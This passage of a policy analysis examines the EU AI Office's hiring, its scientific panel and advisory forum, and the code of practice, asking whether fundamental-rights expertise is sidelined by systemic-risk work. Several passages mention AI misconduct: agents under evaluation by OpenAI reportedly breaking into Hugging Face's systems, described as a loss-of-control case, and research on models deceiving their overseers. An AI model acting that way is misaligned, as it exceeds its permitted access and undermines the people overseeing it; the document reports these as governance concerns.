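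Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, argued early on that the Commission should hire an adviser from outside. They doubted that any EU institution already employed a suitable scientist, and pointed out that the UK and the US had hired researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI. They expected the adviser to influence whom else the Office hired. The Commission advertised the job in November 2024 and received dozens of applications, but the post was still vacant in May 2025.

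Nationality may have been one difficulty. The Commission told Kroet that it preferred a candidate from a European country. In 2023 it had appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist, a post whose holder has a say in penalties for large technology companies. She withdrew after a political backlash, including criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

Matthieu Delescluse became head of AI Safety in December 2025. He had two decades of experience in digital policy, according to Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025). By August 2026 the Office also had a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control. His appointment appears in the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Verification means proving mathematically that a system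 will stay within set limits, or will do so with a given probability. A typical question is whether a self-driving car's controller can ever steer it off the road.

The published descriptions of Delescluse and Abate don't mention fundamental rights, but neither man fits the stereotype of someone from the AI safety community. Delescluse is an expert in digital policy, and engineers used Abate's field, verification, on aircraft and microchips long before chatbots became a concern. Abate's methods could in principle also help with discrimination, but someone would first have to define "equal treatment" as a mathematical condition. Choosing that definition is partly a legal and political decision, and the Office has no adviser for rights to lead it. Its only other adviser works on international affairs.

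Both posts were also still vacant when outside experts finished the code of practice and when the duties for models began to apply. So any influence the Office had on the code's scientific content came from more junior staff and from officials without a scientific role.

### The recruits whose names are public

Transformer's article names three specialists in the AI Safety unit. Jan Brauner, the unit's first staff member, was a researcher at the University of Oxford and at RAND, an American research organisation. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Office also recruited 27 "technology specialists" in hiring rounds in March and July 2024.

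Virkkunen similarly wrote in a parliamentary reply that the majority of the AI Safety staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". This is reassuring, because the unit has to judge whether a model can break into a hospital's network, for example.

However, both pieces of evidence are biased towards systemic risk. Virkkunen was answering Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had enough technical capacity after news about Anthropic's Mythos model. She therefore had good reason to emphasise hackers rather than an expert on indirect discrimination. Transformer was looking for "top technical talent", and its publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks. A journalist interested in discrimination might have found other names. Three people out of about 40 are also too few to characterise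 a unit.

### What the Commission advertised for

The job adverts are better evidence of what the Commission wanted, though they do not show whom it hired. It began in March 2024 with a call for research scientists, computer scientists, software and data engineers and hardware specialists with proven technical experience in AI, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). The team would supervise general-purpose models and analyse their systemic risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The only other vacancies in that round were for administrative assistants.

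The Office then sought legal and policy staff. In July 2024 the European Commission (2024) asked member states to lend it 20 experts: six technologists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists. A job profile from the European Commission (2024) required the policy specialists to have experience with EU digital and AI policy and with international cooperation on technology or innovation policy. In December the Commission opened two more calls, for legal and policy officers. The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described these as "social science profiles", although the legal post required a law degree.

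The call of July 2026 is the most informative because it covers about 40 jobs dedicated to enforcement. It has four profiles: technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technology profile has ten sub-profiles:

- machine learning
- software engineering
- sociotechnical research
- security
- safety
- project management
- audit and compliance
- particular areas of risk
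- computing infrastructure
- forecasting and quantitative analysis

Fundamental rights appear only under particular areas of risk. Candidates should know about one or more of "loss of control, CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), or about other risks, a broad category that includes public health, security and fundamental rights. Each of the four named risks suggests a particular kind of specialist, while the broad category repeats the AI Act's definition of systemic risk almost exactly. A specialist in algorithmic discrimination could apply, but so could a biologist who has never worked on discrimination, and the Office could fill every post of this kind without hiring anyone who works on rights.

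The sociotechnical sub-profile, for scientists who study AI's effects on society, is more promising. It also calls for experience with systems already in use, and many AI ethics researchers do this kind of work. Such a researcher could design the comparison of thousands of conversations that would reveal a chatbot's bias, but could equally well study how people become emotionally dependent on it. Audit specialists might also test for discrimination, although their description mentions only "regulatory requirements" in general.

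For lawyers, the European Commission's call of December 2024 allows a direct comparison with the European Commission's call of July 2026:

| | December 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree and experience | Master's in law and three years | Master's in law and two years, or bachelor's and three |
| Required field | EU digital legislation | EU digital legislation, competition law or product safety law, with hands-on compliance work |
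| Other useful knowledge | Standardisation, market surveillance, data protection, consumer protection | Market surveillance, procedural rights, competition, data protection, cybersecurity |
| Human-rights law | Among the possible tasks | Not mentioned |
| Equality law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The disappearance of human-rights law may reflect a change in the Office's work rather than a step away from rights. In 2024 the Office was preparing guidelines and needed people who could comment on international law. By 2026 it was about to run investigations, and lawyers from competition and product safety know how to obtain documents and write decisions that courts will uphold. The term "procedural rights" fits this explanation because it usually refers to the rights of a company under investigation.

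The drafters also seem not to have checked the wording closely. One paragraph of the 2026 call still describes applicants as wanting to work for the "Platforms directorate", a different part of DG CONNECT. The drafters evidently reused an older text, so an omission may be accidental.

The required experience matters more than the missing phrase. A lawyer who has handled complaints about automated decisions at a data protection authority would probably qualify, because most readings of "EU digital legislation" include data protection law. Ten years of discrimination cases at an equality body might not be enough, even though the call welcomes knowledge of the high-risk sectors where these cases arise, such as hiring and credit. The Office could therefore end up with more expertise in privacy than in other rights.

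The call suggests some blending of the two mandates. It recruits for both Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety from a single pool, and it places technologists beside lawyers in "multidisciplinary" case teams that may also investigate jointly with member states. An expert on bias and an expert on cyberattacks could therefore work on the same case. Whether they do will depend on how many people the Office hires under each heading, which the call does not specify.

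### Why hiring is difficult

Applicants must be citizens of an EU country, which rules out most of the world's AI researchers, including British and American ones. They need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. They must also register with the EU's personnel selection office and may have to sit a computer-based multiple-choice test before an interview. The Commission can make exceptions to the citizenship rule under certain conditions, but the Scott Morton affair showed that doing so can provoke political opposition.

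Besides the formal rule, the Office faces pressure to balance nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that there is probably no fixed quota, only an "implicit political desire" for staff from across the member states. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that the pool of European AI talent is already very small, and that many in it prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels.

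Pay is the most obvious problem. The Office's job postings in 2025 offered salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped shape the AI Act, considered this a good salary in almost any sector except AI, where leading companies can pay technical staff more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to negotiate. Hiring also takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

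Those who do join get a one-year contract, which the Office can extend to a maximum of six years. Experts on loan from national governments can stay for four years in total. A major investigation and the court case that follows could easily last longer than either term, so the Office may lose people who know a company's models when it needs them to defend a decision.

The UK's AI Security Institute has fewer of these restrictions. It accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs and can pay more than normal civil service rates. In August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 in technical roles. It began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU's Office, according to figures Transformer took from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. At least two people left the Office for the institute in 2025, so Grosse-Holz's move to Brussels was not typical.

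The UK's advantage is smaller than it seems, because the institute has no law to enforce, no national authorities to coordinate and a narrower range of risks to study. But it is still more than six times the size of the Office's AI Safety unit, and anyone who wants to work on dangerous capabilities for a European government can earn more in London.

These obstacles hinder hiring for the fundamental rights mandate less than for the systemic risk mandate. Europe has many lawyers who know equality and data protection law, and few of them could earn a million dollars at OpenAI. A Commission salary should look attractive to them and to social scientists at universities. If the Office has few rights experts, the choice of which posts to create is therefore a more likely explanation than the labour market.

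The adverts may, however, make the eventual staff look more technical than they will be. The Commission expects trouble finding engineers, so it has reason to describe technical jobs in great detail and seek a wide range of candidates. Ten technical sub-profiles and one for lawyers do not imply ten technical hires for every lawyer.

### How many of the staff are experts in rights?

The Commission's web page lists technology specialists, administrative assistants, lawyers, policy specialists and economists, but not how many of each. It also gives no breakdown by discipline, by gender, or by whether people came from AI safety or AI ethics research.

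Virkkunen's reply narrows the possibilities only slightly. If the AI Safety unit has about 40 people and most of them are technical, fewer than 20 are not, and some of those must be managers, assistants and policy officers. But technical staff may also have expertise in rights. A computer scientist who spent years measuring errors in facial recognition across ethnic groups would count as technical and would be well suited to investigate a biased model. There is not even a rough statement of this kind for Regulation and Compliance.

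The Office can also borrow expertise. According to Virkkunen's reply, the EU's cybersecurity agency supports DG CONNECT, which also has its own cybersecurity unit. The Office has already worked with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights on the questionnaire for impact assessments. Borrowed experts are useful for a questionnaire, which takes months and has a clear end, but less so when a case team has to decide within days what to ask a company about its training data, because someone on the team must first recognise that the data raise a question about discrimination.

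The 2027 recruitment could settle much of this. The Commission will know how many people it hired as sociotechnical researchers, how many as specialists in each risk, and how many of its new lawyers have worked on discrimination. It could publish these totals without identifying anyone.

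## How were the outside advisers chosen, and who are they?

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed two groups of outside advisers to the AI Office: a scientific panel of 60 experts on general-purpose models and an advisory forum of 174 stakeholders. AI safety researchers are the largest recognisable group on the panel, which can formally warn the Office about a dangerous model. Rights organisations sit on the forum, which gives advice when the Commission or the member states ask for it.

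### The rules for choosing the panel

The AI Act only outlines the scientific panel. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets these conditions:

- The panel has at most 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.
- Each EU country has between one and three nationals on it, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the EU.
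- At least four-fifths of the members come from these 30 countries.
- If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.
- Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

Each country is guaranteed one seat on the panel, unless no suitable person from that country applies or honoring the guarantee would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

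The regulation also requires the Commission to look for scientific, technical or "sociotechnical" expertise, including knowledge of "fundamental rights and equality, as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" give the Commission a lot of freedom, but rights are still part of the selection.

It is unclear whether the phrase was in the Commission's first draft. In its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), the Future of Life Institute proposed a new version of the clause that names fundamental rights and equality, without marking which words it had added. In its explanation, the institute argues only for a list of technical fields, which suggests that the Commission's draft already mentioned rights. In any case, the institute, which is known for its work on extreme risks, included rights in its version, although it also wanted "particular attention" to technical depth.

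### What the call asked for

The Commission invited applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) repeats the regulation's general criterion almost word for word, but leaves out applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality. The regulation still required the Commission to consider rights, but a lawyer deciding whether to apply would have read the call's version of the criterion, which does not mention them.

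Candidates had to prove expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- evaluating models
- methods of risk assessment
- technical ways to reduce risks
- systemic risks from misuse and deployment
- cyberattacks
- the provider's own security
- "emergent" systemic risks, such as deceptive behaviour and self-replication
- measuring the computation used in training

Rights appear in two of these fields. The call lists "fundamental rights assessments" under evaluation, between deployment evaluations and economic analysis. It lists discrimination, fairness and risks to fundamental rights under misuse and deployment, alongside chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Because expertise in one field was enough, the Commission could have filled all 60 seats without choosing anyone who had worked on rights.

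The Commission explained the call's focus by saying that the rules on general-purpose models were about to apply and it wanted help with them. That is a fair reason for including the five or so purely technical fields. It does not explain the missing phrase, since providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks to fundamental rights.

Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, as well as "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. Including the study of AI's effects made social scientists and lawyers eligible. The impact requirement probably still favoured professors over people who handle complaints at an equality body and publish little.

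### The case against national quotas

Kai Zenner, who runs the office of European Parliament member Axel Voss, blamed the quotas on the member states in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). The Commission needed their approval for the regulation, and by his account they used this to secure seats for their own nationals. He doubted that every small country, such as Malta or Cyprus, had someone ready to advise on the most advanced models, and he urged the Commission to use the exception for gaps in expertise.

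He wanted people who had tested the leading companies' models from outside, and thought that "the more specialized a profile on advanced AI, the better". Earlier European expert groups had consisted of AI generalists, and he called their results mixed. He also asked for members in their twenties and thirties who would do the work, rather than "a panel of retirees". He did not mind if some members had industry ties, such as research grants or contracts to attack a model and find its weaknesses, as long as enough others had none.

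Zenner's criteria do not mention fundamental rights. That omission makes sense if the panel's main job is to judge whether a company has properly tested its model for cyberattack skills. But a specialist in testing models for deception may know no more about discrimination than the generalists Zenner complained about.

The quotas also have some merit. National authorities can ask the panel for help, and they may find it easier to work with someone who knows their country. A model that gives good advice in English may give poor advice in Latvian or Maltese, and people who speak those languages are more likely to notice. Dan Saattrup Smart, the Danish member, is known for benchmarks that compare language models in smaller European languages.

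The quotas were less of an obstacle than Zenner feared, because they apply to members' nationality, not where they live or work. Mantas Mazeika, one of the two Lithuanians, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and the only Irish member teaches at Cambridge.

### Where the 60 members come from

The European Commission lists the members with their nationalities. Of the 60, 49 are from the EU or the EEA, one more than the minimum of 48. All 27 EU countries have at least one member. Norway and Iceland have one each, and Liechtenstein has none. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three, the maximum.

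The other 11 members come from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom (two each), and from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. The regulation protects seats only for the EEA, so the Swiss member is an outsider too, although Zenner counted Switzerland among the countries with protected seats.

The Commission could give at most 12 seats to outsiders and gave them 11. No quota influenced whom it chose for these seats, so the choices are evidence of what expertise it wanted. At least nine of the 11 work on AI safety, cybersecurity or biological threats, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. None is known mainly for law or ethics. The Commission apparently looked beyond Europe for expertise in systemic risk.

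### What they work on

According to the Commission's page, most members work in academia and the others in public-sector bodies, independent research or civil society. The page says that the members cover the eight fields listed in the call, but it gives no breakdown by field. It leaves out the call's examples, and with them the word "rights".

The table below counts members by main field, though any such count can only be approximate. It places each member once, by current work rather than original training, and combines AI safety research with policy work on the most advanced models. "Security" includes protection against biological threats. The placements rely on members' widely known jobs and research, not on the Commission's published biographies, so a few may be wrong. The last row includes anyone whose main field is unclear or who fits two fields equally well.

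| Main field | Members | Number | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and evaluation | Anderljung, Andriushchenko, Bengio, Brundage, Gleave, Hernández-Orallo, Hilton, Hobbhahn, Mazeika, Moës, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Pacchiardi, Paleka, Schoots, Stix, Wijk, Wisakanto | 17 | 3 |
| General machine learning and computer science | Abate, Boeva, Budinská, Cygert, de Rijke, Del Ser, Gómez-Pérez, Heintz, Nowaková, Tuyls, Verdun | 11 | 4 |
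| Security | Lenders, Mouratidis, Nelson, Pannu | 4 | 2 |
| Law | Castets-Renard, Finck, Herbosch | 3 | 2 |
| Ethics and social science | Chatila, Radu, Simon | 3 | 2 |
| Doubtful | See below | 22 | 12 |

Some advisers are hard to classify by field. Abdelnabi, Fritz, Jin, Lukošiūtė, Saattrup Smart, Samwald and Zelinka each work in two of the technical fields. Abbas, Chen and David probably belong with AI safety. Growiec is an economist who writes about extreme risks from AI, and Quattrociocchi is a computer scientist who studies misinformation. Mogensen is best known as a member of Iceland's parliament, and Stojmenova Duh as Slovenia's digital minister. The main fields of Gové, Leoste, Mattila, Menelaou, Mykhailiuk, Nikiforova, Vieru and Wac are unclear.

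The panel leans towards systemic risk, even though many members are hard to classify. At least 17 members come from AI safety, or about 26 if every borderline case is counted there. Six come from law, ethics and social science combined. That group would reach 18 only if it included both politicians, Growiec, Quattrociocchi and all eight unclear members, which is unlikely.

The figures for women are based on first names, which are an unreliable guide. By this count, 25 of the 60 members appear to be women, including Jin, Nelson, Pannu and Schoots, whose first names leave some doubt. That is fairly close to balance overall, but women are less evenly spread across fields, with three among the 17 members in AI safety and four among the six in law, ethics and social science.

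### The safety researchers and the lawyers

Several members come from the organisations Zenner had in mind. Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Hjalmar Wijk works at METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a research institute that looks for weaknesses in models and their safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), Mazeika helped create a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, as well as safeguards that are hard to remove from models anyone can download.

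A few institutions account for many of the seats. The University of Cambridge says five members hold or have held posts at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence: Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany claims another three: Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin. People who have worked together can start quickly, but they may share assumptions about which risks matter.

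The members on the other side are Céline Castets-Renard and Michèle Finck, both law professors, and Judith Simon, a philosopher who works on the ethics of information technology. Raja Chatila is a roboticist who has spent much of the past decade on AI ethics. He is one of the few members who could explain to a lawyer how a system works and to an engineer why its errors are unfair.

The panel's lawyers may not all be experts on rights. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) discusses a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He concludes that OpenAI had to report it under the Act but that similar incidents in future may escape the duty. If he is the Belgian member of that name, as seems likely, at least one of the panel's three lawyers works on systemic risk. Specialists in systemic risk can also have skills relevant to rights.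 CAIS describes Mazeika's research as covering "machine ethics", and testing a model for dangerous knowledge requires many of the same skills as testing it for bias.

At least four members had helped to chair the drafting of the code of practice: Bengio, Castets-Renard, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald.

### The chair and vice-chair

The members recommend a chair and a vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës.

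Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the Leverhulme Centre and was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats that could end civilisation. His career places him on the safety side. But in 2019 he and the philosopher Stephen Cave argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* against splitting the debate about AI into camps for near-term and long-term harms. Of the panel's members from AI safety, he is probably the most likely to put discrimination on its agenda.

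Moës is an economist who has led The Future Society, an organisation that works on AI policy. In November 2026 it was one of the three organisations behind the open letter on dangerous cyber capabilities. According to Uuk, they demanded full enforcement of the rules on models, up to fines and removal from the market. Moës's position breaks no rule, because the regulation guards against ties to AI companies but not to organisations that campaign for stricter enforcement, though a company under investigation might still raise it.

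### How independent are they?

The regulation bars members from having contracts with an AI provider that could affect their independence. The call is stricter, at least on paper, because it excludes anyone who has any contract with a provider. Neither text bars former employees. Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls worked at Google DeepMind. Applicants had to declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, and the Commission must publish the declarations of those it appointed.

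Institutional ties are harder to judge. Apollo Research and METR have tested unreleased models in cooperation with the companies that made them. The regulation's rule covers the expert's own contracts, but a member whose employer needs a company's goodwill to get early access to its models may be reluctant to accuse that company. Excluding everyone in this position, however, would have left the panel without most of the people who have seen an advanced model before its release.

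A different problem is that Alessandro Abate is both a member of the panel and the Office's lead scientific adviser. The Commission's page, last updated in November, still lists him as a member. The regulation does not forbid holding both roles, since the Commission is not an AI provider. However, panel members may not take instructions from anyone in their work for the panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An adviser inside the Office presumably has a superior there. Abate could also vote to send the Office a warning and then advise it on how to respond.

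Abate may have stopped taking part, the Commission may not have corrected the list, or he may step aside when the two roles conflict. The panel's secretariat is responsible for managing conflicts of interest, but the AI Office provides that secretariat, together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. One vote in 60 will rarely decide anything, so the overlap matters mainly because the Commission presents the panel as a source of independent advice.

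### What the panel can do

The panel's strongest power is to send a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. This takes a simple majority of members, or 31 votes if all seats are filled. The draft had required a larger, "qualified" majority. The Future of Life Institute objected that this was too strict a requirement for a warning that doesn't oblige the Commission to act, and the final regulation adopted the lower threshold.

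The Office must deal with an alert within two weeks. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when that information arrives. It can then request documents, evaluate the model, demand changes or close the alert. The institute also wanted the Office to publish a summary of each decision, but the regulation does not require this. It also does not list alerts among the documents that the secretariat must publish, so the public might never learn that the panel had warned the Office and the Office had done nothing.

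The panel can also obtain information from companies, but with more difficulty. Suppose some members suspect that a popular chatbot gives worse legal advice to users with foreign-sounding names, and want to see the provider's bias tests. Only a rapporteur, a member whom the Commission has put in charge of a task, can make the request, and at least 20 members must support it. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is proportionate, considering the company's trade secrets. If the Office agrees, the Commission asks the company for the documents.

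Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may see the answer. If they found evidence of discrimination, the other 57 members would have to vote on an alert relying largely on what these three told them. The members would also have to agree that the bias is "specific" to advanced capabilities, so the vote would depend partly on how they interpret that word.

These thresholds favour systemic risk. The 17 members who clearly work on AI safety need three more members to support an information request. The six in law, ethics and social science need another 14 for a request and another 25 for an alert. Experts don't vote strictly by discipline, and a researcher who tests models for deception may be just as troubled by proof of racial bias. But someone has to suspect the bias first and then persuade many colleagues from other fields.

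Members can start work on an alert without being asked, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the Office has requested. This helps the Office direct the panel's attention. A professor with a full-time job is more likely to spend three weeks on a paid question about cyberattacks than on an unpaid one about housing benefit.

The panel has one formal link to the Act's protections against biased hiring tools and banned practices. National market surveillance authorities can ask it for help with anything they supervise under the Act, and the Office must answer within two weeks. If the Office agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. A small country's authority could get expert help with a CV-ranking program this way if a panel member knows about such programs. The panel may not have such a member, because the Commission selected members for their knowledge of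 general-purpose models.

### The panel's first months

The panel's early work has followed the same pattern. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Virkkunen about monitorability, recursive self-improvement, and incidents in which companies lost control of their models. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading its written reasoning. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI.

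The background was a break-in over the summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got into Hugging Face's systems. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes this as a real-world case that met three conditions for loss of control: the agents had a goal that nobody intended, were capable enough to act on it and worked in a setting that did not stop them. The paper is by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts with Bengio as co-chair. The panel also concluded that somebody had neglected basic cybersecurity, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. On the day of the EU meeting, Virkkunen said publicly that the AI Act was adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

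As a result of the meeting, panel members contributed questions to the information requests that the Office then sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This happened within about four months of the panel's appointment.

At that second regular meeting, on 23 November, the members met in person for the first time and began to plan their work in five areas:

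- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

These are almost the same risks that the Office named in its July call for staff. Fundamental rights are not among them, though they could come under "socio-technical risks", a broad term for harms that arise from how people and institutions use a technology. That heading also covers manipulation. The Office invited members to propose further topics, so Castets-Renard or Simon could suggest discrimination.

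The emergency meeting about loss of control is not evidence of bias, because the incidents had just happened and a panel on systemic risk needed to address them. The plan for regular work is better evidence of whether the panel is biased, because it was not a response to an emergency.

### The advisory forum

The forum is larger and more varied. Article 67 of the AI Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and within the commercial group between large companies, small ones and start-ups. The European Commission says it selected the 174 members from more than 700 applications. Members serve for two years and can renew once.

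Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), and three bodies that write technical standards.

Several members are well known for work on rights. Abeba Birhane, who directs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, is one of three members from Ireland (ADAPT Centre, *Trinity College Dublin & ADAPT’s Dr Abeba Birhane Elected*, 2026). Karolina Iwańska represents the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which defends civil society groups, and Zuzanna Warso represents Open Future, a digital policy think tank. Some organisations have people on both bodies. The Spanish research centre TECNALIA (2026) has Javier Del Ser on the panel and Erkuden Ríos on the forum.

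On 16 November 2026 the members elected two co-chairs. Laura Lázaro Cabrera represents the non-commercial members. She is deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, where she leads work on equality and data, and has advised public institutions on biometric surveillance and automated decisions, according to the Council of Europe's *Laura Lazaro Cabrera*. Catarina Santos Nunes represents the commercial members. She is chief operating officer and head of compliance at Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells predictive analytics to businesses.

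So an expert on fundamental rights shares the leadership of the forum, while a scholar of existential risk leads the panel. Their powers are very different:

| | Scientific panel | Advisory forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 individuals | 174 members from industry, civil society and academia |
| Subject | Mainly general-purpose models | The whole AI Act |
| Formal warning to the Office | Yes, with a simple majority | No |
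| Documents from companies | Yes, if a third of members and the Office agree | No |
| Formal advice | On request or on its own initiative | At the request of the Commission or the AI Board |
| Seat for the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights | No | Yes, permanent |

The AI Board in the table brings together representatives of the member states. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*. It could criticise the Office in that report, and its members can speak to journalists. But if Birhane and Iwańska suspected that a model discriminated, the forum could not make the Office examine their evidence within two weeks, which the panel can do. They would have to persuade panel members to act or use the same complaints channel as everyone else.

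Legislators gave the two bodies different jobs, and a forum that includes companies could hardly have access to their competitors' documents, so its weaker position does not show that the Commission wanted to sideline rights. But the people with the most experience of discrimination still have no formal way to raise an alarm.

The two bodies have some contact. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës attended the forum's November meeting to discuss how the two might work together, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The Office also briefed the forum on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, which are the panel's usual subjects. Members then discussed either AI agents or AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Companions would suit a joint project, because assessing them requires research on manipulation as well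 as knowledge of privacy law and children's rights.

### Complaints about the forum

Most of the published criticism concerns the forum and began before it existed. Thirty organisations and five individual researchers wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the Office's director, in April 2026. The Commission had stopped taking applications seven months earlier but had not announced the members or a first meeting. The signatories included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and the European Network Against Racism.

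Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* explains that the delay mattered because, without the forum, the Office and the AI Board discussed subjects such as the bans and the duties on fundamental rights mostly among themselves. Groups needed contacts and a presence in Brussels to influence those discussions, so a disability organisation in Sweden or an anti-racism group with two employees had little chance of doing so.

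The Commission closed the calls for the panel and the forum in September 2025 and announced both bodies on the same day, so the forum's delay does not prove that the Commission gave systemic risk priority. The panel was still in place two months before the Office could enforce the rules on models, but the forum came too late to advise on the AI omnibus, because negotiators had already reached a political agreement in May.

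In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL, which had coordinated the letter, counted 36 registered non-profits among the forum's 174 members. It objected that only a fifth of the seats went to groups that promote rights and the public interest, and asked whether the forum would become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses".

The figure of 36 is a rough measure. Trade associations are often registered as non-profits, so some of the 36 may represent industry. The figure probably excludes academics such as Birhane, many of whom work on rights. A better count would use the Act's distinction between commercial and non-commercial interests. Each side has its own co-chair, so rights groups have a leader who can speak for them even if they are a minority.

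Some members have defended the arrangement. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, had just received a seat on the forum when she welcomed it as continuing Europe's habit of bringing different disciplines and interests together.

There seems to be much less debate about who is on the panel. Zenner's article appeared seven months before the appointments, and much of the comment since then has come from employers congratulating staff who were appointed. CAIS, for example, wrote that the panel's mandate "sits squarely" within its own aim of getting safety research into regulation. ECNL similarly describes the forum as the only formal body that guarantees civil society a role.

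## How did the code of practice treat risks to fundamental rights?

The code of practice treats discrimination, invasions of privacy and other harms to fundamental rights as possible systemic risks, but it leaves each provider to work out whether its model poses them. Signatories must always assess four other dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The first two drafts also required them to assess large-scale discrimination. The experts who wrote the code removed that requirement in March 2025, and after protests they strengthened the rules on rights but did not restore it.

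### Who wrote the code

The AI Office organised the drafting of the code, but outsiders wrote it. The office opened a call for participants on 30 July 2024, according to the European Commission, and held an online kick-off meeting on 30 September. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, puts the final number of participants at nearly 1,000. They came from industry, universities and civil society and joined four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it.

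Participants could comment, but 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The Office chose them for their expertise and lack of financial interests, and aimed for a mix of genders and regions. Three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the group leaders, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The backgrounds below are the jobs the chairs were widely known to hold around the time of their appointment.

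| Name | Role | Background | Later on the scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair, transparency and copyright | Computer scientist, ELLIS Alicante | No |
| Alexander Peukert | Co-chair, transparency and copyright | Law professor, Frankfurt | No |
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, transparency and copyright | AI researcher, Stanford | No |
| Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair, transparency and copyright | Law professor, Ottawa | Yes |
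| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk assessment | AI researcher, Medical University of Vienna | Yes |
| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, risk assessment | AI governance researcher, Oxford | No |
| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Designer, formerly at the UK's AI safety institute | No |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical mitigation | Computer scientist, Montreal | Yes |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | Head of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank | No |
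| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | Former UK government adviser | No |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, governance | Stanford fellow, former member of the European Parliament | No |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, governance | AI governance researcher, Stanford | No |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, governance | Centre for the Governance of AI | Yes |

Three of the four who later joined the scientific panel had worked on systemic risk. The fourth, Castets-Renard, was the code's vice-chair for copyright, according to the University of Ottawa, so she had no formal part in choosing the list of risks.

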